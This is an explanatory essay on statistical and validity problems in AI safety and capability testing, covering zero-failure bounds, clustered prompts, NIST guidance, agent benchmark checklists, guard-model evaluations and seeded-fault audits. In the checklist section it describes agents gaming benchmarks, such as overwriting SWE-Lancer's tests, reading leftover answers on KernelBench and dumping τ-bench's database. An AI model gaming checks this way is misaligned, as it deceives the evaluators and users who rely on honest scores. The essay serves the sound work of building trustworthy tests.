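Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the safety case format itself. In Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she uses "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks people asked to make that argument will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook danger. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, she explained why she had opposed requiring safety cases in the United States after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the first objection she listed was confirmation bias. *Safe by design?* (2020) quotes a talk in which she told engineers who use hazard analysis to prove safety that "you are using it wrong and your goal is futile".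 She wants them to use it to find problems early enough to change the design.

Some of her opponents concede part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject the idea that engineers write them only after finishing the design, but they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that she gives the Nimrod too much weight and that data from places like the North Sea oilfields do not support her. A rail engineer in *NYTimes* agreed with her about the bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. He said the safety case on his own project, which employed 50 people over three years, had helped them keep track of which hazards they had dealt with as colleagues came and went.

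The more constructive reply is to make searching for danger part of the developers' job. Under a method called Assurance 2.0, developers look systematically for defeaters and record each one and how they resolved it. They can resolve a defeater by showing through closer analysis that it does not apply, or by changing the system or the argument. They can also write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also recommends looking for reasons why a system may be unsafe, and warns that leaving the safety case until the end of development adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe.

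Recording doubts is sensible, but the Nimrod safety case suggests that it is not enough. Its writers had left two in five risks unresolved, and officials signed it off anyway during a PowerPoint presentation. A procedure should therefore also state who can refuse to sign while a serious doubt remains unresolved. It would also help if someone other than the developer wrote the countercase, since a developer can fill it with doubts that are easy to answer. Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" and give front-line staff a major role in writing them.

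The claim also determines how much testing the evidence has to include.

### What a clean result rules out

Let *p* be the true failure rate. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

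*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of exactly 1%, the equation gives 298.1, so the pharmacists need 299 conversations without a failure. With 520 such conversations the limit is 0.57%, and with 2,100 it is 0.14%.

The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 95% chance of failing the test. It is not the probability that an assistant that passes meets its limit. How many bad assistants pass depends on how many take the test, as in the example with 100 systems, and on how often each one takes it. If the true rate is 1%, a developer who keeps drawing new sets of 299 questions and reports only a clean run has about a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts. Running the test again after a fix is legitimate, but the fixed assistant is a new version, so the count restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can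 introduce a new fault, and that long operation without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it did not.

Requiring a perfect score can also lead the chain to reject an assistant that meets the claim. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the claim allows, would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. The chain can avoid most of these wrongful rejections by planning a longer test that allows one or two failures.

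| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 97% |

All three designs give the same protection against passing an assistant whose failure rate is at the 1% limit. The chain must choose one before testing, because extending the test to 473 trials after seeing one failure in 299 gives the assistant a second chance to pass, which the table does not account for.

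### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit rules out high rates, but people often want to choose between two low ones. Suppose a developer says that a new version of a model has halved the rate of some harmful behaviour, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and offers as evidence a clean result on 520 prompts. This is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the rate is still 0.1%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.05%:

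[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who began 50% sure that the rate was still 0.1% should now be 44% sure, so the clean result is very weak evidence for this claim. The developer can still truthfully say that the rate is below 0.57%, but both of the rates being compared were already below that.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. The table is based on Kaur's figures and starts from a 50% belief that the higher of two rates is the true one.

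| Rates compared | Belief in the higher rate after no failures | Belief in the higher rate after one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the top right figure, observing one failure makes the higher rate less likely because, at a rate of 1%, testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts. For the rarer behaviours, observing one failure changes belief more than observing no failures does.

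The clean result is weak evidence in the second row mainly because a model that fails 0.1% of the time will often show no failures in a test of this size, and only partly because the two rates are close together. Even if the alternative were a model that never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, and belief in the 0.1% rate would fall only to 37%.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *L* be the harm of releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm of an unnecessary delay. Release is the better choice when the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1/*L*, so the likelihood ratio must be below 1/(*L* × prior odds). For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. Kaur calculates that a test with no failures then needs 915 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of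 1% from half that rate, 9,204 prompts for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for only the first of these tests.

These figures are for fixed lists of prompts. Each attempt by a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's replies may provide more evidence, if such attackers break unsafe systems far more often than safe ones. But a campaign of 100 messages, each based on the last reply, counts as one trial, not 100.

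Few developers publish enough for a reader to do any of this arithmetic. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge whether the trials were independent.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Test writers often take one idea and vary it, for instance by asking what dose of a drug is dangerous, first as a worried parent, then as a nurse, then as a novelist. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well, so testers learn less from ten versions than from ten unrelated questions.

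Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If *n* prompts come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the prompts are worth roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. A ρ of 0 means that one result reveals nothing about the rest of its group, and a ρ of 1 means that the whole group passes or fails together. Suppose that 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 3.7, so they count as about 140 prompts, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.6% to 2.1%.

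Kaur cautions that this is only a rule of thumb, because it corrects the variance of an average, whereas the limit depends on the chance of seeing no failures. The better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same 52 groups and correlation, this model gives a limit of about 1.3%, equivalent to testing around 225 independent prompts. The rule of thumb therefore overstates the problem here, but even the beta-binomial limit is more than twice the one that ignores grouping. A very cautious reader could count each group as a single trial, which gives a limit of 5.6%.

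A test with no failures also gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to cluster. The testers must estimate the correlation from another source, such as an earlier version of the model that did fail, or state the limit for several plausible values. It is better to reduce the problem when writing the test, usually by spending time on new situations rather than on rewording old ones. By the same rule of thumb, 520 prompts in 260 pairs would count as 400 independent prompts, giving a limit of about 0.75%.

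Running one prompt 50 times shows how consistently the model answers that prompt, but not how it answers others. Beta-binomial models can also account for this repetition, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends them to get more from small tests. Its estimates from five trials per task closely followed those from 80. If an AI agent keeps a memory between tasks, an early result can influence later ones. Testers can make the trials independent again by resetting the memory before each one, but then they are no longer testing the agent as customers will use it after a month.

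### What NIST's statistical models add

A related question for benchmarks of ability is whether a score describes only the questions in the test or all questions like them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

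The difference affects how certain a score is. Suppose two models each score 80% on 200 questions. Model A answers 160 of the questions correctly every time and the other 40 wrongly every time. Model B has an 80% chance of being right on any question. Let *B* be the variance between questions, *W* the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and *K* the number of runs per question. The variance of the estimate of generalised accuracy is then

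*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*).

Only the second term applies to benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. After one run, the standard error for generalised accuracy is 2.8 percentage points for both models. Ten runs reduce it to 0.9 points for model B but leave it at 2.8 for model A, so only new questions can make model A's results more certain.

Both patterns appeared on real tasks when Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task is solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other is judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one problem to the next, so those results are closer to model A's. Users who get a wrong answer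 from model B may get a right one by asking again, but this won't help with the 40 questions model A gets wrong.

The report recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a system answers a question correctly equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties vary around an average. In NIST's data, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging, with similar central estimates. It relies on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who then assumes that the higher-ranked system is better at science would have false confidence, even though the ranking is correct for those questions.

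Evaluators can also use the models to find weak assumptions in a test's design. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 systems, so a procedure that requires "30% hard questions" may not produce the intended mix of difficulty.

The benefit is smaller for safety claims. Mixed models use both successes and failures to estimate how results vary, and ability benchmarks supply many of each. When a safety test has no failures, the estimate of how failures vary depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions. Testing weaker systems on the same prompts might help, because their failures would at least show which prompts tend to produce failures together.

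### Harms too rare for testing to rule out

The pharmacy chain would presumably want far fewer than 100 dangerous recommendations a day. One every ten days would mean a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 independent test conversations with no dangerous recommendations. At a minute each, a pharmacist would need 5,000 hours to score them. Automatic scoring would make the test practical, but a scorer that misses half the dangerous answers doubles the upper limit the test can place on the failure rate, and more trials will not reveal a kind of danger the scorer cannot recognise.

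Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

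Littlewood and Strigini put the question the other way round and asked what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no prior opinion, after *t*₀ hours without failure the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the odds of another thousand are therefore even, and reaching even odds for a billion hours takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but in their example, concluding from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably last a million hours requires believing nearly that much before the test begins. A developer's good record is not enough to justify such a belief. After ten successes in ten projects, and with no other information, the expected chance that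 the next project succeeds is only 11/12.

AI assistants are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because testers can run thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that rare-failure claims can be tested when a system seldom receives inputs and can process them quickly. They calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, whereas one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. Claims about tasks that users only occasionally give an assistant could be easier to test for the same reason. Computing time is then no longer the main obstacle, but testers still need enough realistic prompts that are not variations of one another, and a trustworthy way to score the answers.

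Finding and fixing failures does not remove the difficulty either, because the most frequent failures turn up first. Each later failure takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Developers often add a second safeguard, such as a filter that checks the model's answers. Suppose the model recommends a dangerous dose in 1 conversation in 1,000 and the filter misses 1 dangerous answer in 100. Multiplying the two gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, but only if the filter is as good at catching the model's actual mistakes as it was at catching the dangerous answers in its own test. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far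 more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. An unusual drug name, for example, could well confuse both the model and the filter.

The chain could instead collect the model's real mistakes and check that the filter catches them. The filter would have to catch 299 out of 299 to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If the model makes one mistake per 1,000 conversations, collecting 299 mistakes would take about 299,000 conversations, almost the same number as testing the model and filter together. The chain saves work only if it can find mistakes faster than customers would run into them, and mistakes found that way may not be typical.

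For the rarest and worst harms, the assurance case therefore needs evidence besides clean test results. Kaur recommends that developers say so explicitly and name the other evidence they rely on. Richard and colleagues would add an expiry date for the evidence, monitoring after release and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Changing the system may take less work than any of this. If the assistant could only copy doses from a table that pharmacists had checked, the chain would no longer need an estimate of how often the model invents a dangerous dose, though it would still need a test of how often the assistant picks the wrong row.

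## Writing rules that make a test measure what it claims

The pharmacy chain's 299 clean conversations would prove little if the assistant could pass without knowing the right doses, or if the pharmacists marked dangerous answers as safe. More conversations would only make the chain more confident in a misleading figure.

τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, had this kind of problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that gave an empty reply to every request. It passed 38% of the airline tasks. An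 agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35%.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A test has task validity if a system can complete the task when, and only when, it has the ability under test. It has outcome validity if the grader records a pass when, and only when, the system has completed the task. Zhu and colleagues require both:

has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ receives a pass.

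τ-bench broke the first link. The grader was right that the booking had not changed, but leaving it unchanged took no knowledge of ticket rules.

This also makes other agents' scores hard to interpret. Since 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, an agent that completed half of the possible tasks and wrongly attempted nearly all of the impossible ones would score about 35%. So would an agent that declined most of the impossible requests but completed none of the possible ones. Reporting scores separately for possible and impossible tasks would distinguish these agents with almost no extra work.

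SWE-bench Verified has a problem with the second link. It asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software and grades each fix by running tests, but a wrong fix can still pass them. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong, presumably because the leading agents' scores were so close together.

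Grading errors do not affect all systems equally. Let *s* be the share of tasks a system really completes, *f* the share of its failures that the grader passes, and *m* the share of its successes that the grader fails. The reported score is

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Suppose a grader passes 20% of failures and never fails a success. A system that completes 10% of the tasks scores 28%, and one that completes 80% scores 84%. The weaker system gains 18 points and the stronger one gains 4, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 56. If the share of failures that pass were the same for every system, evaluators could estimate it once and correct all the scores. It probably differs, because some systems write wrong code that looks more plausible, and the grader will pass more of their failures.

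Whether an error creates false confidence depends on what the reader hopes to find. A score that is too high gives false confidence to a buyer who wants a capable coding agent, while a regulator checking whether a model can break into computers gets it from a score that is too low, because the model then looks safer than it is.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for people who build or use agent tests. They studied 17 benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used when presenting models between January 2024 and March 2025. They combined their findings with published reports of flaws, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has one part each for task validity, outcome validity and reporting. An assessor gives each applicable item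 one point or zero.

Many of the items are specific enough for an outsider to check. The table pairs some of them with failures on well-known benchmarks.

| Check | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the agent away from the answers and the grading code | On SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work |
| Clear leftover data before each task | On KernelBench, correct results stayed in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent could read them |
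| Vary every kind of input that could matter | KernelBench's tests changed the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data, which overstated correctness by about 31 points |
| Prevent success by listing every possible answer | On τ-bench, an agent could pass some tasks by printing the whole database |
| Freeze the test environment at release | On OSWorld, 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke as websites changed, which understated one agent's score by 28 points |

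SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive to prevent cheating. But an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, so it could replace each test with one that always passes.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had gaps in reporting. Eight were published without acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. This may be the most damaging result for readers, who can allow for a flaw only if they know about it.

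The scoring is the weakest part of the method. SWE-Lancer satisfied eight of the ten items on task validity, including two about outside services, which it passed because it uses none. BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, satisfied six, so SWE-Lancer scored higher even though an agent could get a perfect score on it without solving any task. Averaging makes sense when faults add up, but a single fault, such as letting the agent reach the answers, can invalidate the whole result. A procedure based on this checklist should identify the items whose failure alone invalidates a result and report them separately from the total.

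The best evidence that the checklist helps is its use on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent adds a command to a database query to make the database pause if a guess is correct, then learns the answer from the delay. The grader checked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the command never ran. This error inflated scores by 32.5 points, which is presumably the 33-point reduction in overestimation that Zhu and colleagues report as the checklist's main practical result.

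They found a second error by following the item that recommends an automatic solver, a program that completes each task to prove the task is possible. During trial runs, agents always succeeded at one type of attack, which was suspicious. The attack was supposed to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server directly. Blocking direct access lowered the agents' success rate by 10%.

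These corrections are real, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction. But CVE-Bench tests hacking ability, so its old scores made agents look more dangerous than they were. For a regulator, the checklist removed a false alarm. To show that it can prevent false reassurance about a dangerous ability, the checklist would have to raise a score that was too low, as an audit of OSWorld would.

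The study also does not show how many flaws the checklist misses. It based the checklist partly on faults in the benchmarks it then audited, so the checklist was bound to find some of them. Several of the researchers had also built CVE-Bench and knew its code better than most users of a checklist would. A fairer trial would give the checklist to one group of evaluators, give another group the same amount of time without it, and compare the flaws they found in benchmarks that neither group had seen. Nobody measured whether any reader's beliefs or decisions changed, and a buyer who had ignored CVE-Bench would have had no false confidence from it to correct.

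Zhu and colleagues warn that later versions of these benchmarks may differ from the ones they examined. The later *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers at Princeton University, reports that grading errors in τ-bench distorted measurements of how well agents predict when they are likely to fail. Almost every agent scored better on this measure when the researchers used a verified subset of tasks without the known errors.

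Errors in an answer key can make a perfectly calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure of each answer and is right 95% of the time. If the key is wrong for one task in ten and marks the agent's correct answers there as mistakes, the agent's measured accuracy falls to about 86%, nearly ten points below its stated confidence. Measuring false confidence in people requires a correct answer key for the same reason.

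### Safety tests with shortcuts

Two studies from 2026 examined the validity of safety tests more directly. The first concerns guards, models that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. Evaluators test a guard on recorded actions labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) examines whether crude rules can predict those labels without any understanding of safety.

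Simple shortcuts can score well on some safety datasets. In a sample of 576 records from LinuxArena, a test of agents in live software environments, attacks tended to use shorter commands than honest work. Given one random attack record and one random honest record, guessing that the one with the shorter average command was the attack would be right about 91% of the time. In a dataset derived from AgentDojo, which covers four areas of work, a lookup table of the tools that usually appeared in unsafe steps scored 0.90 out of 1. Its score dropped to 0.50 on an area of work that was left out when the table was built.

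That score is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions that a guard blocks with the share of its blocks that are justified. A useless guard can score high on it when most actions are unsafe. In a third dataset, derived from AgentHarm, 525 of the 731 recorded steps are unsafe, so a guard that blocked every step would score 0.84. TS-Guard, a model built for this job, scored 0.90, only 0.06 higher.

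The dataset is lopsided because harmful interactions average about seven recorded steps and harmless ones fewer than two. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave each interaction equal weight, TS-Guard's score fell to 0.72. A guard that blocks everything would fall further, to about 0.54, so TS-Guard's lead over it grows from 0.07 to 0.18. This wider lead makes the lower score better evidence that TS-Guard works.

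Even if a crude rule can predict a test's labels, real guards may not use that rule. The cue behind the rule may also be legitimate, since a tag that marks text as coming from an untrusted source is relevant to safety. To test whether guards rely on such cues, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 steps from the AgentDojo data and changed one cue at a time. Replacing tool names with meaningless ones raised the block rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, by 11.5 percentage points. Rewording the tag on untrusted text lowered it by 8.3 points. Both differences remained after they subtracted the effect of a placebo edit that changed only the spacing.

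Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the edits changed only its false alarms. They had little effect on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. No human independently checked that the edits kept the meaning of each step. The study is therefore good evidence that simple cues can predict the labels in these datasets, but only weak evidence that guards in general depend on those cues. It explicitly avoids concluding that the benchmarks are broken. It recommends holding out whole areas of work and reporting results per interaction as well as per step, which would be a sensible rule for any such test.

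The other study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), examines whether tests with different names measure different things. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and looked for a few underlying traits that would account for the differences between models. Three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77% of the variation.

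Some benchmarks measure largely the same thing. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89, so good results on both are little more evidence than a good result on one. Models with higher ability on these two tend to have lower ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would do very well on the first two and fail the third completely, so its average score across the three would be a poor measure of its judgement.

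Scores on Do-Not-Answer, another benchmark of refusals, correlated with scores on a test of truthfulness rather than with those on the other refusal benchmarks. A company that cites Do-Not-Answer as evidence that its model refuses harmful requests should explain this discrepancy.

The contextual harm trait needs more caution. It rests mainly on AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks whose graders search answers for set phrases. Scores on the two may vary together partly because they share a grading method. Regrading both sets of answers with a different method would be an easy way to test this.

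Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen questions could reproduce a model's score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. But a short test that reproduces the long test's score will also reproduce any mistakes in it.

### What the new guidance requires

Governments have begun to write down practices like these. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks of language models and agents, and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

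In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is the network's first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It builds on AI 800-2 but still linked to the January draft of that document.

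The table draws on both documents and follows an evaluation from start to finish.

| Step | What the evaluator should do | Error it blocks | What the evaluator still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define | State the purpose and the exact ability before testing | Choosing a meaning to suit the score | The definition |
| Select | Read test questions and record what each benchmark really measures | Trusting a benchmark's name | How many questions to read |
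| Tune | Adjust prompts on different questions from those in the final score | Fitting the prompts to the test | How to divide the questions |
| Grade | Compare an AI grader with human judgements | Passing failures | Sample size and acceptable disagreement |
| Debug | Read records of what the model did | Missing a shortcut or a broken task | Which records to read |
| Report | Qualify the claims and share details | Readers concluding too much | The wording |

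The rule on tuning is the most specific. The network suggests keeping two to five questions for first experiments, using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and saving the other 20–30% for the final score. It calls reusing the same questions for tuning and scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Holding questions back for scoring makes the final score less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly has a standard error of 1.8 points if all 500 count towards the score, but 4 points if only 100 do. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share.

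The rule on grading leaves more room for false confidence. The network asks evaluators to compare an AI grader with human graders on a "representative sample", but sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement. An evaluator could comply by checking 20 answers and finding no disagreement. The grader could still be wrong about nearly 14% of all answers, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

When dangerous answers are rare, even a large representative sample can contain too few of them to test an AI grader. If 1% of the pharmacy assistant's answers are dangerous, 200 random answers will include about two dangerous ones. A grader that labelled every answer safe would agree with the pharmacists on the other 198, and the evaluator could truthfully report 99% agreement. The rule should require enough dangerous answers in the sample to measure what share the grader catches, and require the evaluator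 to report that share separately.

The document mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. It refers readers to other sources, including the paper by Zhu and colleagues, for problems specific to agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still give a good score to a manager who reads far too much into it. The AI 800-2 draft at least has a practice on qualifying claims.

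NIST started to fill one of these gaps in November with a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's current name for AI, and uplift is the extra help people get from it compared with, say, an internet search.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), another draft from August 2026, is more general. It describes a method for building a custom assessment of any kind of AI system, from simple statistical models to agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. An organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. It then defines and constructs the measurements, applies them, and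 finally "synthesises and interrogates" the results.

This order prevents the common error of starting from an available benchmark and justifying it afterwards. But the organisation still chooses the objectives and measurements and interprets the results. A pharmacy chain that made "customer satisfaction" its objective could complete all four stages without checking any doses.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires developers to demonstrate that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, so it covers much of what task and outcome validity cover. External validity means that the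 result also holds in real use, and reproducibility means that another team could obtain it again. These standards are demanding if someone competent judges the developer's evidence, but otherwise they have little effect.

### Prescriptive rules or stated goals

The documents differ in how much they leave to the evaluator. Prescriptive rules specify an action, such as running an agent that does nothing and reporting its score, while goal-based rules specify what the test must achieve, such as external validity, and let the evaluator choose how.

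One argument for setting goals rather than prescribing methods is that no fixed set of tests could suit a hiring tool, a coding agent and a medical chatbot. NIST wants AI 200-2 to be adaptable for this reason. NIST also describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge", and a rule that requires today's method could force evaluators to keep using it after better ones appear. NIST has outlined a separate standard on AI testing, which it likewise plans as a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements and objectives. Zhu and colleagues accept that new abilities may bring problems their checklist does not cover.

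Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, argues from experience that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He expects auditors and executives to press for a standard version of AI 200-2, which he thinks would destroy much of its value. He also reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Before relying on an evaluation, he would ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they used those measurements, what limited the results and what they did not test.

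These are good questions, but τ-bench suggests they aren't enough on their own. Its developers were presumably trying to build a valid test and could have answered all four sincerely, yet an empty reply passed 38% of the airline tasks. Trying an empty reply takes a few minutes, and a developer who has to report the result will find the flaw without needing to suspect it first. Specific rules are most useful for errors like this, which capable people repeatedly overlook but which can be checked for quickly.

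Prescriptive rules also help outsiders. A buyer can see whether a report gives the do-nothing score, but needs considerable expertise to judge whether a test "reflects real use". Discretion is most dangerous when the person exercising it benefits from a favourable answer. New York's law on hiring tools had this weakness, because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them. A developer that may define "valid" for its own test has much the same conflict of interest.

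An evaluation procedure can fix some steps and leave others flexible. The network wants scoring criteria and graders to be the same for every model in a comparison, since otherwise a difference in scores may come from the grading. It allows prompts to vary when the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 leading models, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. A high score from a single run could therefore easily mislead someone who plans to let an agent work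 alone.

Requiring five runs per task would still be wrong for some tests, because adding new tasks improves an estimate of average accuracy more than repeating old ones. Five runs are also too few to show that an agent is consistent on any one task, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all five about 59% of the time.

Whether a rule should require evaluators to repeat tasks depends on the claim. An evaluator who reports only average accuracy could spend the whole testing budget on new tasks. One who supports a claim that an agent can work without supervision should have to repeat tasks and report the share on which the agent succeeded every time. Someone other than the developer should have to approve the reason for any exception to this requirement, and the report should print that reason beside the score.

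## Checking that the procedure finds faults known to be there

An evaluator can follow every rule for building a valid test and still miss most of the faults in a system. The pharmacy chain could measure how often its pharmacists miss dangerous assistants by giving them some that it has deliberately made dangerous, without telling them which ones. Their clean report on a new assistant is useful evidence of safety if they catch 18 out of 20, but very weak evidence if they catch only 3.

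Passing an evaluation is evidence that a system is sound only if a faulty system would probably have failed. Ordinary use of the procedure rarely shows whether it would have, because when a system passes, nobody yet knows whether it had a fault. With a seeded fault, the person who planted it knows what the procedure should find. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, describe the same method for software inspections, in which researchers put defects into source code and count how many the inspectors find. They also warn that professionals are hard to recruit, that volunteers only have time for small examples, and that sceptics can always say their own code is different. Automated AI auditors ease the first two problems because they can repeat an investigation as often as the budget allows, but sceptics can still say their own systems are different.

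### Planting faults and scoring the evaluators

For the pharmacy chain, the exercise would have five steps.

1. Choose faults that would make the claim false, such as confusing two drugs with similar names or ignoring kidney disease. Include some that are hard to find, because a set that everyone finds cannot separate a good procedure from a mediocre one.
2. Put each fault into its own copy of the assistant, and confirm that it is there by asking questions that should trigger it.
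3. Add sound copies. Otherwise, evaluators could get a perfect score by failing everything.
4. Give all the copies to evaluators who don't know which are faulty or how many there are. Ideally they don't know that it is an exercise.
5. Score the evaluators' sensitivity on the faulty copies and their specificity on the sound ones. Decide beforehand how to count "inconclusive".

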